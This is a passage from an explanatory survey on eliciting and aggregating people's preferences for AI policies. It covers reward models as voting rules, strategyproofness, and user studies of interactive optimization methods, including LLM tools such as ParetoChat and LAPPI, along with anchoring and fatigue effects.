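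Only 17 of the 40 papers involved real decision makers, though 24 used real or realistic problems. In one of the more convincing tests, a wine expert and a field manager negotiated a harvest schedule by accepting or rejecting one proposal at a time. In many other papers, the researchers played the decision makers. Two papers used test problems that were guaranteed to have a shared solution if people stated their preferences in a particular way. These tests show that the programs can find compromises, but not whether people who disagree would accept them.

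### Which voting rule pooled comparisons follow

Developers of language models usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward model to them. Halpern and colleagues explain that this amounts to a voting rule. If every reply can have any score, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks replies by how often they win against a randomly chosen alternative, as the Borda count does. Some developers first replace the answers on each pair with the majority's answer, and the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat by majority.

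Suppose six people with person 1's preferences and four with person 2's each compare every pair of the seven policies. P2 wins 50 of its 60 comparisons and P5 wins 44, so the ordinary fit ranks P2 first. But P5 wins every majority vote, because the six always outvote the four. Keeping only the majority's answer to each comparison therefore removes all of the minority's influence here, even if the aim is to remove noise.

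The Borda count also depends on which alternatives people see. Suppose the company adds two near-copies of P5, each one point worse on one criterion. Everyone prefers P5 to the copies, but only the four prefer P2 to them. P5 now wins 64 comparisons and P2 wins 58, so the winner changes. This matters for language models because they often produce many versions of the same answer. Giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others solves the problem, but somebody has to decide when two answers count as similar.

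Another problem arises when a reward model has to calculate scores from features of the replies. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test such models against two requirements.

- If everyone prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply should score higher.
- If the majority's choices form a ranking that the model can represent, the model should produce that ranking.

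They prove that fitting a linear reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any similar convex loss, can violate both requirements. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, so fitting many other pairs better can reverse the model's ranking of a pair on which everyone agrees. The proof uses constructed cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. They also construct a rule that meets both requirements.

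Averaging each person's weights always meets the first requirement, because if every set of weights ranks one policy above another, so does their average. It fails the second, since it picks P2 for the group of six and four. This failure is a weak objection to averaging, because the second requirement would let the six ignore the four completely.

Sometimes the majority's choices don't form a ranking. Suppose three people each care about a different criterion and must choose among P1, P3 and P4. Two prefer P1 to P3, two prefer P3 to P4, and two prefer P4 to P1. According to *Multiple Objective Mathematical Programming with Respect to Multiple Decision-Makers*, when there are more than two criteria, a majority consensus exists only under strong symmetry conditions.

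A maximal lottery handles such cycles by choosing at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or mixture of options beats the lottery on average. Here each policy gets a probability of one third. Halpern and colleagues report that training a model toward such a lottery gives the best possible worst-case guarantee on total welfare when the data are anonymous comparisons. In this example, though, adding P2 to the list would be better, since P2 beats each of the other three policies by two votes to one.

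### What an average hides

Halpern and colleagues compare a reply that is worth 2 to everybody with one that is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a company that cares about inequality would choose the first. It could, for example, subtract some multiple of the standard deviation from the average. The standard deviation is 0 for the first reply and 1 for the second.

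The usual data aren't enough to apply such a rule. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person is enough to find a group's average weights but not how much people differ. Two are enough to find the whole distribution.

The second answer helps distinguish a group split into two firm camps from one whose members are all nearly indifferent. If each person answers two questions about the same trade-off, members of firm camps give matching answers, while indifferent people's answers match only about half the time. The company therefore has to record which answers came from the same person, information that many datasets lack. The proof assumes linear weights and complete freedom in choosing the questions, so in practice the company would probably need more than two answers per person.

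Some people's preferences may also be harder to learn than others'. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes taking this into account when deciding whose feedback to collect, so that the model learns everyone's preferences reasonably well.

### When people exaggerate

Members of a group have a reason to exaggerate. When the company averaged targets, person 2 asked for (60, 85, 50) and got P2. If she had asked for (60, 100, 35), the average target would have been (65, 80, 55.5), and her favorite, P3, would have won. She can also exaggerate her weights. If she claims to care only about harm avoidance, P3 beats P2 by 73.5 to 69.3 in the group of two. Comparisons can be manipulated too. In the group of six and four, the six could get P5 by pretending that P2 is the worst policy on the list.

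A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for groups, one based on averages and one on max-min, are not strategyproof. With the first, a single labeler can ruin the result by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method for k labelers may achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options.

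Wojtowicz and colleagues are more optimistic. Under their assumptions, a company can pick a person at random and follow her preferences, or settle each question by a vote that counts only which side people are on. Nobody gains by exaggerating under either method. In the group of two, the random draw gives P5 half the time and P3 the other half. Compared with P2, person 1 loses about 2.8 points on average and person 2 is about as well off. The loss can be far larger when a majority with a weak preference overrides a minority with a strong one, but it was limited in all four of their datasets.

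They also show that ordinary training on pooled comparisons works much like picking labelers at random, if the model gives each answer as often as people chose it. The six people gain from lying about P2 only if developers then train the model further toward its top-scoring answer, as they usually do.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using the median of people's weights, which a single extreme answer can't move far. Their guarantee assumes that any level of one feature can be combined with any level of the others. If the features are the company's criteria, this assumption rules out conflict between them, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the seven policies.

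A disadvantage of asking people how strongly they feel, rather than asking for a yes-or-no vote, is that they can exaggerate. Keeping answers secret helps a little, because a person needs some idea of what the others will say before she can choose a useful lie. But Brunelli points out in *A study on the anonymity of pairwise comparisons in group decision making* that someone who knows the group's average and her own answers can work out limits on everyone else's. In a group of two, she can calculate the other person's answers exactly.

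### Keeping several policies

The company could also offer both P3 and P5, so that each person gets her favorite. A portfolio like PALM's could serve this purpose. Halpern and colleagues mention other ways to use a set of policies, such as showing several answers side by side or combining them into a consensus statement.

Offering a choice works well when a policy mainly affects the person who chose it. But if person 2 values harm avoidance because she worries about what other people will do with the assistant's help, giving her P3 doesn't address her concern. The group would still have to agree on a minimum level of harm avoidance for every policy offered, and people could choose freely among the policies that meet it.

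### Who sets the criteria

Whoever sets the criteria can change the result without changing anyone's answers. If the company drops the autonomy criterion and people keep their rates for the other two, averaging selects P2 instead of P5 for the group of nine and one.

Pajasmaa describes three ways to organize a group. In a partner association, the members share responsibility and agree on a decision rule in advance. In a team or a committee, one person has the final say. Committee members talk to each other, while team members talk only to the person in charge. In seven of the papers, a person in charge or a moderator had an important role, and the person in charge often decided how much weight each member had. One disaster-response study allowed unequal weights for members but tested only equal ones, because the researchers saw no unbiased way to set them.

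Wojtowicz and colleagues leave the question of who should set weights and floors to governance. They observe that the choice of labelers already settles it implicitly in ordinary training.

A reasonable rule would let anyone affected by the system add a criterion, but not remove one that others care about. An unnecessary criterion does little harm because people can give it no weight, but their answers can't make up for a missing one. The analyst would still have to reject duplicates, or someone could list harm avoidance three times under different names. The company should also choose the scale and the combining rule before anyone answers. In the group of seven and three, a person who had already seen the answers could get either P2 or P5 just by choosing the scale.

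## Testing whether the elicitation worked

After the company has asked its questions and adopted P5, the decision maker may say she is happy with it. But she might have said the same about P2 if the session had started there, or if she had been tired enough. Nobody has a list of her true preferences to compare with the result, so any test of the elicitation must be indirect.

### What can be measured

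Researchers often get around this by writing the preferences down in advance as a hidden value function. They can then calculate how far the final choice falls short of the best one. Ceyhan uses the formula

(best value − value of the choice) / (best value − worst value),

with the best and worst values on the Pareto front. At the earlier trade-off rates of 1, 0.5 and 0.8, the best policy is P5 at 160.8 and the worst on the front is P3 at 142.5. If a session ends at P2, which is worth 158.0, the shortfall is 15 percent. If the company drops P3 from the list, the same choice has a shortfall of 40 percent, because the range is now much smaller. Shortfalls are therefore hard to compare between problems.

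Researchers can also count the questions, ask people how much effort the session took and how confident they are in the result, and change the preferences halfway through to see whether the method adapts. Afsar and colleagues list 15 properties that an interactive method should have. Some apply to the whole session, such as capturing the person's preferences, leaving her in control and not letting her stop too early. In the learning phase, she should be able to explore any part of the front and change direction easily. In the decision phase, the method should help her find the best solution and convince her that she has found it.

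The 48 experiments that Afsar and colleagues reviewed measured only 7 of the 15 properties. Eighteen checked whether the method reached the preferred solution, 6 asked whether people were convinced by it, 2 asked whether the method had captured their preferences, and 1 measured mental effort.

A good result on one measure can hide a bad result on another. If a program shows the decision maker only P2 and P7, she has to answer only one question and will be confident in her answer, but she will never have seen P5. A very responsive program follows a careless request as closely as a careful one. Afsar and colleagues think it is unrealistic to give any method an absolute score, partly because a method's performance depends on the problem and on the person using it.

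### Three methods and 164 students

A 2024 experiment at the University of Málaga measured several of these properties at once. In it, 164 economics and business students had to balance economic, social and environmental criteria in a sustainability problem. E-NAUTILUS was used by 64 of them, NIMBUS by 44 and the reference point method by 56. E-NAUTILUS is a version of NAUTILUS in which the user picks one of several better points at each step.

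The students learned about the problem and their method two weeks before their sessions, which lasted about 45 minutes. They answered some of the program's questions after the first and fourth rounds and the rest at the end, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | Reference point method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with own performance (1 to 7) | 5.21 | 5.49 | 4.79 |
| Learned more about the problem (1 to 7) | 5.23 | 5.21 | 4.74 |
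| Average time in minutes | 16.1 | 14.1 | 13.5 |
| Restarted at least once | 9% | 43% | 18% |
| Stopped because they had a satisfactory solution | 50 of 64 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 56 |
| Result close to what they had imagined | 26 of 64 | 17 of 44 | 7 of 56 |

E-NAUTILUS users reported the least effort. They rated how hard they had to work at 3.84 on average, compared with 4.60 for the reference point method, and their average for tiredness was only 2.95. Yet they spent the most time, and all of them went through at least four rounds, while about 45 percent of NIMBUS users and 36 percent of reference point users stopped sooner. Time and number of rounds would therefore have been misleading measures of effort.

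NIMBUS seemed the most responsive. Its users gave it 5.46 for reacting to their preferences, and they were the most satisfied with their final solutions. They were also the most frustrated, at 4.22 against 3.51 for E-NAUTILUS. The experimenters suspect that some users who restarted hadn't understood which classifications NIMBUS accepts. One student complained, "With different values, it gave me the same solution." That can happen when a person sets limits that are too tight.

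The reference point method didn't perform best on any of the main measures, even though a target is easy to state. The experimenters think its users struggled to work out which targets would give them a satisfactory solution.

The last row of the table is hard to interpret. A student who imagined high scores on all three criteria and then found this was impossible has learned something, but her result would count as far from what she had imagined. Users of the reference point method also write down what they want, which might have made the gap more noticeable. But 16 of the method's 56 users stopped because they couldn't reach a good compromise or couldn't make the method work, so disappointment probably explains part of the result.

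Each group had its own session, so other differences between the sessions could have affected the scores. The problem was an assigned exercise, and none of the students had to live with the result. The questionnaire had 29 items, so one or two differences could easily look significant by chance at the 5 percent level. Most importantly, the experimenters didn't analyze which solutions the students chose, so the experiment shows that starting from a poor point feels easier, but not that it leads to better decisions.

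The experimenters suggest exploring with a method like E-NAUTILUS, then fine-tuning the result with one like NIMBUS. The scores are consistent with this suggestion, though none of the students switched methods.

### Programs that answer in place of people

Testing several methods on the same people is hard because a person who has solved a problem once knows more the second time. Finding suitable people is also hard. In the review by Afsar and colleagues, 30 of the 48 experiments used human decision makers, but 18 of those had only one, who was often an author of the paper. Only 4 experiments included experts on the problem.

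An artificial decision maker is a program that answers a method's questions in place of a person. If the questions are comparisons between two solutions, a value function is enough, because the program can score both and pick the higher one. Setting targets is harder, because a value function that ranks P5 above P2 doesn't determine which target to ask for next.

Some artificial decision makers have a steady part, which contains fixed core preferences, and a changing part, which reacts to the current situation. The program uses both to generate each target, and the tester measures how far the final solution is from the steady preferences. In another design, the program chooses a favorite solution in advance and makes requests within a cone around it. The cone narrows during the session to imitate learning. *Comparing reference point based interactive multiobjective optimization methods* (Chen,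 Miettinen and colleagues, 2023) proposes artificial decision makers that first gather information to find a region of interest and then refine solutions within it.

A tester can run such a program from fifty starting points without fatigue affecting the results, which helps find faults such as a method's inability to reach P6. But these runs can't show whether people would find a display confusing or feel that they lacked control. A tester can build in anchoring (staying too close to whatever one saw first), but this shows only what would happen if people anchored to that degree.

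A deeper limitation is that the tester chooses the right answer before the session begins. As the cone narrows, the program approaches that chosen favorite, but a person may not have a favorite when the session starts.

### ParetoChat and requests in ordinary language

The language model that played the decision maker in Ceyhan's tests of NIMBUS and the reference point method also tested ParetoChat. ParetoChat translates a request into weights, targets, priorities or limits. An ordinary optimization program then computes a solution, and ParetoChat explains it and asks for feedback.

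In one example, a user wants to balance the cost of deliveries against their speed. ParetoChat gives both equal weight and finds a solution costing €9,000 with an average delivery time of 36 minutes. The user asks for around 30 minutes, so ParetoChat sets a target and finds a solution with an average of 34 minutes for €25,000. The user thinks this costs too much and asks for something in between. ParetoChat limits the search to the range between the two solutions and finds one with an average of 35 minutes for €14,000.

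As before, the model playing the decision maker had no access to the formula behind the values. The table gives averages over 30 runs for each row, with results for NIMBUS, the reference point method, and ParetoChat in that order. The curved formula penalizes the squared distance from the ideal point, so improving a poor score is worth more than improving a good one.

| Problem and hidden formula | Solutions viewed | Runs that found the best solution | Average shortfall |
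|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 2 criteria, weighted sum | 14.0 / 13.3 / 5.3 | 22 / 7 / 15 | 1.0% / 2.8% / 0.8% |
| Knapsack, 3 criteria, weighted sum | 17.8 / 18.1 / 6.1 | 0 / 7 / 1 | 6.4% / 1.6% / 4.2% |
| Knapsack, 4 criteria, weighted sum | 14.8 / 19.5 / 5.6 | 3 / 14 / 5 | 6.2% / 1.6% / 6.5% |
| Partition, 2 criteria, weighted sum | 10.5 / 9.5 / 5.6 | 17 / 19 / 20 | 0.3% / 0.4% / 0.4% |
| Knapsack, 2 criteria, curved | 18.8 / 15.0 / 6.6 | 15 / 16 / 9 | 0.2% / 0.1% / 0.7% |
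| Knapsack, 3 criteria, curved | 20.9 / 25.0 / 6.6 | 0 / 4 / 1 | 1.5% / 0.7% / 3.3% |
| Knapsack, 4 criteria, curved | 15.7 / 21.5 / 5.4 | 2 / 9 / 1 | 2.5% / 1.2% / 3.4% |
| Partition, 2 criteria, curved | 10.6 / 8.7 / 5.7 | 21 / 27 / 18 | 0.1% / 0.0% / 1.1% |

With ParetoChat, the model viewed only about 5 to 7 solutions. It always had the largest average shortfall under the curved formula, and the results under weighted sums were mixed.

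The model viewed few solutions with ParetoChat at least partly because ParetoChat returns one per request, while NIMBUS and the reference point method can return several. The model made between 6 and 9 requests on average with every method. It tended to stop too early. When Ceyhan told it to go through at least 15 rounds on the three-criteria problems with weighted sums, it viewed about 11 solutions and found the best one in 9 runs instead of 1. The average shortfall fell to 1.7 percent, about the same as with the reference point method. But ParetoChat's share of the computing time rose from under 5 minutes to 11, compared with about half a minute for the reference point method.

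These results also show why the shortfall shouldn't be the only measure. On the two-criteria knapsack problems, ParetoChat's average shortfall was slightly smaller with the curved formula than with weighted sums. But its final choice beat only 89 percent of the other solutions on average, compared with 96 percent for weighted sums. Squaring the distances probably gave the worst solutions such bad scores that every other loss was small by comparison.

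### When the translation goes wrong

The repeated requests for the lowest delivery delay, described earlier, came from Ceyhan's test on real courier data. ParetoChat gave delay a large weight and found a solution with a total delay of 288 minutes. The second request produced the same solution, and the third produced one with 285 minutes. When the user named the method that puts one criterion strictly first, the new solution also had a delay of 285 minutes, but it was worse than the previous one on another criterion and no better on any, which can happen because the courier software doesn't guarantee optimal solutions. The misunderstanding added only 3 minutes of delay, but the user couldn't have known that beforehand.

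ParetoChat also translated similar requests differently. On data from another city, it gave delay strict priority when the user asked "Now minimize delivery delay", but gave duration only a large weight when the user asked "Now minimize pickup duration". In the first city, the user later asked for a solution between two earlier ones, which had pickup delays of 4 and 5 minutes, and got one with a pickup delay of 8 minutes.

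The simulated tests might understate such problems because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, played the decision maker and translated its requests. A model may phrase requests in ways it can easily interpret, but a person might not. Newer models might translate better, but a company would still need to test them with people.

### LISTEN and LAPPI

Even a system that interprets a person's statements perfectly can use only what the person has told it. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked people with relevant experience to describe what they wanted from a flight, a pair of headphones or a university exam schedule, and then to rank the best options. A language model saw the description but not the ranking, and had to choose from as many as 4,938 options. In one version it repeatedly adjusted a set of weights, and in the other it picked winners from small batches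 and then chose among them.

Both versions generally did better than simple rules such as weighting everything equally. The version with weights did better on the headphones task when the researchers removed strict requirements, such as a maximum price, from the description. That makes sense because weights can't represent a strict limit.

Other people also read the descriptions and made their own choices, and many picked an option that the original person hadn't ranked at all. Each task had only four such readers, but their choices suggest that a short description leaves a lot undecided. If a program misreads a request, a company should check whether people would have understood it any better.

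*LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) uses a conversation to set up the optimization problem itself. A language model suggests places to visit on a trip, scores them according to what the user likes and estimates how long each visit should take. A separate program then plans the route. Twelve people each planned three trips, two with versions of LAPPI and one with Google Maps, web search and ChatGPT.

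Participants were significantly more confident in the plans they made with LAPPI, but did not rate those plans significantly higher for reflecting their preferences. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a real difference. The extra confidence may also have been justified because all the LAPPI plans kept to the time limit, while 4 of the 12 ordinary plans didn't. Still, a company that asked only about confidence would not know whether LAPPI had captured people's preferences better.

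### Explaining the solutions

One of the LAPPI users wanted to know why the program had left out certain places. Such an explanation could help a decision maker notice that a program has misunderstood her. *Enhancing the decision-support capabilities of interactive multiobjective optimization with explainability* (Misitano, 2024) introduces three methods for this purpose. R-XIMO shows people how their stated preferences affected the solutions and helps them state new preferences. INFRINGER models a person's preferences with readable rules, and XLEMOO uses rules to describe the solutions that match those preferences.

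Suppose the decision maker sets a target of (70, 70, 80) and gets P5, whose harm avoidance is only 60. She might respond by raising the harm avoidance target. A good explanation would identify her autonomy target as the obstacle. If she lowers it to 70, the achievement function selects P6, and harm avoidance rises to 66.

An explanation can also be wrong. When the user in the delivery example asked for about 30 minutes, ParetoChat said it was searching for the time closest to that target. It returned a 34-minute solution, although the list contained one that took exactly 30 minutes and cost €100,000. Ceyhan considers the result sensible because the user had earlier asked for balance, but the user would have believed that 34 minutes was the best available.

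Even a correct explanation can influence the decision, since "your autonomy target is the obstacle" sounds like advice to lower it. Asking people whether they liked the explanations is therefore a weak test. A better test is to give explanations to only half the participants and check whether that half gets what they ask for in fewer rounds than the others, and whether their final choices depend less on where they started.

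### Staying close to the starting point

Sun and colleagues describe a well-known kind of anchoring experiment in which people estimated the length of the Mississippi after reading either that it was more than 200 miles or that it was less than 20,000 miles. Their average estimates were about 700 and 10,000 miles, respectively. Both groups' errors are easy to measure because the river has a true length. Researchers who study preferences have no such figure for how much the decision maker values autonomy, so they look for answers that change when only the starting point changes.

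In *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, Buchanan and Corner (1997) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the starting solution influenced the final choice with the Zionts-Wallenius method but had no significant effect with free search. The 84 students worked on a problem with three criteria. Each group had only 21 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It is therefore better evidence that the Zionts-Wallenius method anchors people than that free search doesn't.

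Later work found anchoring in the questions used to build value functions. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* examined the question in which people name the score halfway in value between the worst and the best. Sun and colleagues report that the analyst's starting point biased people's answers and could affect the final decision. The bias was smaller when the analyst used a counter-anchor or gave no starting point.

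Sun and colleagues also describe research on swing weighting, which starts with the most important criterion, and on a similar method that starts with the least important. In a task with known correct weights, both methods gave too much weight to the less important criteria. A company that uses swing weighting might therefore get weights that are too close to equal.

Warning people about anchoring or paying them to be accurate often has little effect. Changing the task seems to work better, for instance by asking people why the starting point might be wrong. Before the decision maker accepts P5, the analyst could ask her to make the best case for P2.

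### Tiredness and inconsistent answers

There is less direct evidence about fatigue than about anchoring. Ceyhan cites 1997 observations by Korhonen and Wallenius that people make mistakes and return to options they had rejected. People also often stop after a few rounds, though not necessarily because they are tired. The Málaga tiredness scores are useful, but they are self-reported and don't show whether tired students made worse choices.

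Repeating some questions gives a more direct measure. Suppose the decision maker gives the same answer both times to 82 percent of the repeated questions. If her underlying preferences haven't changed and she makes mistakes independently at the same rate each time, that rate is 10 percent, since

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

No model could then be expected to predict more than 90 percent of her answers, so a model that predicts 85 percent would be doing well. The calculation will overestimate this limit if she remembers her earlier answers. The analyst should therefore leave plenty of time between the two questions and change the layout, or ask about a slightly different pair with the same trade-off.

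If her later answers switch in both directions, and do so more often toward the end, she is probably tired. If nearly all the switches are toward the policy with more autonomy, her preferences have probably shifted, and treating the differences as random mistakes would hide this.

### Did she learn what she values, or was she led to it?

Suppose the decision maker began by preferring P2 and now consistently prefers P5. Sun and colleagues point to behavioral research showing that people often construct their preferences while answering questions. If she did, the analyst may have no earlier, truer preference to recover. The change in her answers would then not be an error in itself, and her consistency now wouldn't prove that she preferred P5 before the session.

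It makes sense to ask what caused the change and whether she would accept that as a good reason. She might have read some of P5's replies and realized how much she dislikes being lectured, a reason she could give openly. If she prefers P5 because it was the first policy on the screen, she would probably not accept that as a good reason. No single test can separate these two kinds of cause, but several easy checks can help.

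To test whether the starting point affects people's choices, the analyst can randomly assign half of a group to start at P2 and half at P4. If 60 percent of the first half and 30 percent of the second end up choosing P2, the starting point determined the choice of at least 30 percent of people, apart from sampling error. With 50 people in each half, the margin of error for the difference is about 19 percentage points. The analyst can then show everyone the policies they missed. If the two halves now make similar choices, the earlier difference was probably due to what they had seen. If they still differ, the session itself may have shaped their preferences.

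If there is only one decision maker, the analyst can run a second session with her from another starting point. She will remember the first, so getting the same result twice is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups.

The analyst can ask the decision maker whether she would switch from P2 to P5 and, later in the session, from P5 to P2. If she refuses both times, she may be torn between them, or she may dislike losses and stick with whatever she has. Showing her the two policies side by side, with neither as the current one, can help distinguish between these explanations. The analyst should also vary the order of the criteria. If helpfulness always comes first, people may give it too much weight whatever their starting point, and their agreement would be misleading.

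The analyst can test the fitted model on held-out comparisons, but needs to choose them carefully. The seven policies form 21 pairs. For a decision maker with trade-off rates of 1, 0.5 and 0.8, equal weights correctly predict 18 of her 21 choices without any elicitation. A high score on random pairs may therefore be little evidence that the elicitation worked. The informative pairs are those where the fitted model and a simple alternative disagree, such as P1 and P6.

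A week after the session, the analyst can show replies from P2 and P5 to her again, without labeling the policies or reminding her which one she chose, so that she can't simply defend her earlier decision. If she now prefers P2's replies, the session may have had only a temporary effect, though new experiences during the week could also have changed her preference.

If her choice keeps depending on where she starts, the company should show her the pattern and let her decide again, rather than average the results and report precise weights. She may find a reason to prefer one policy, or she may conclude that she can't rank P2 and P5, in which case the company can choose between them on other grounds and record that it did so.
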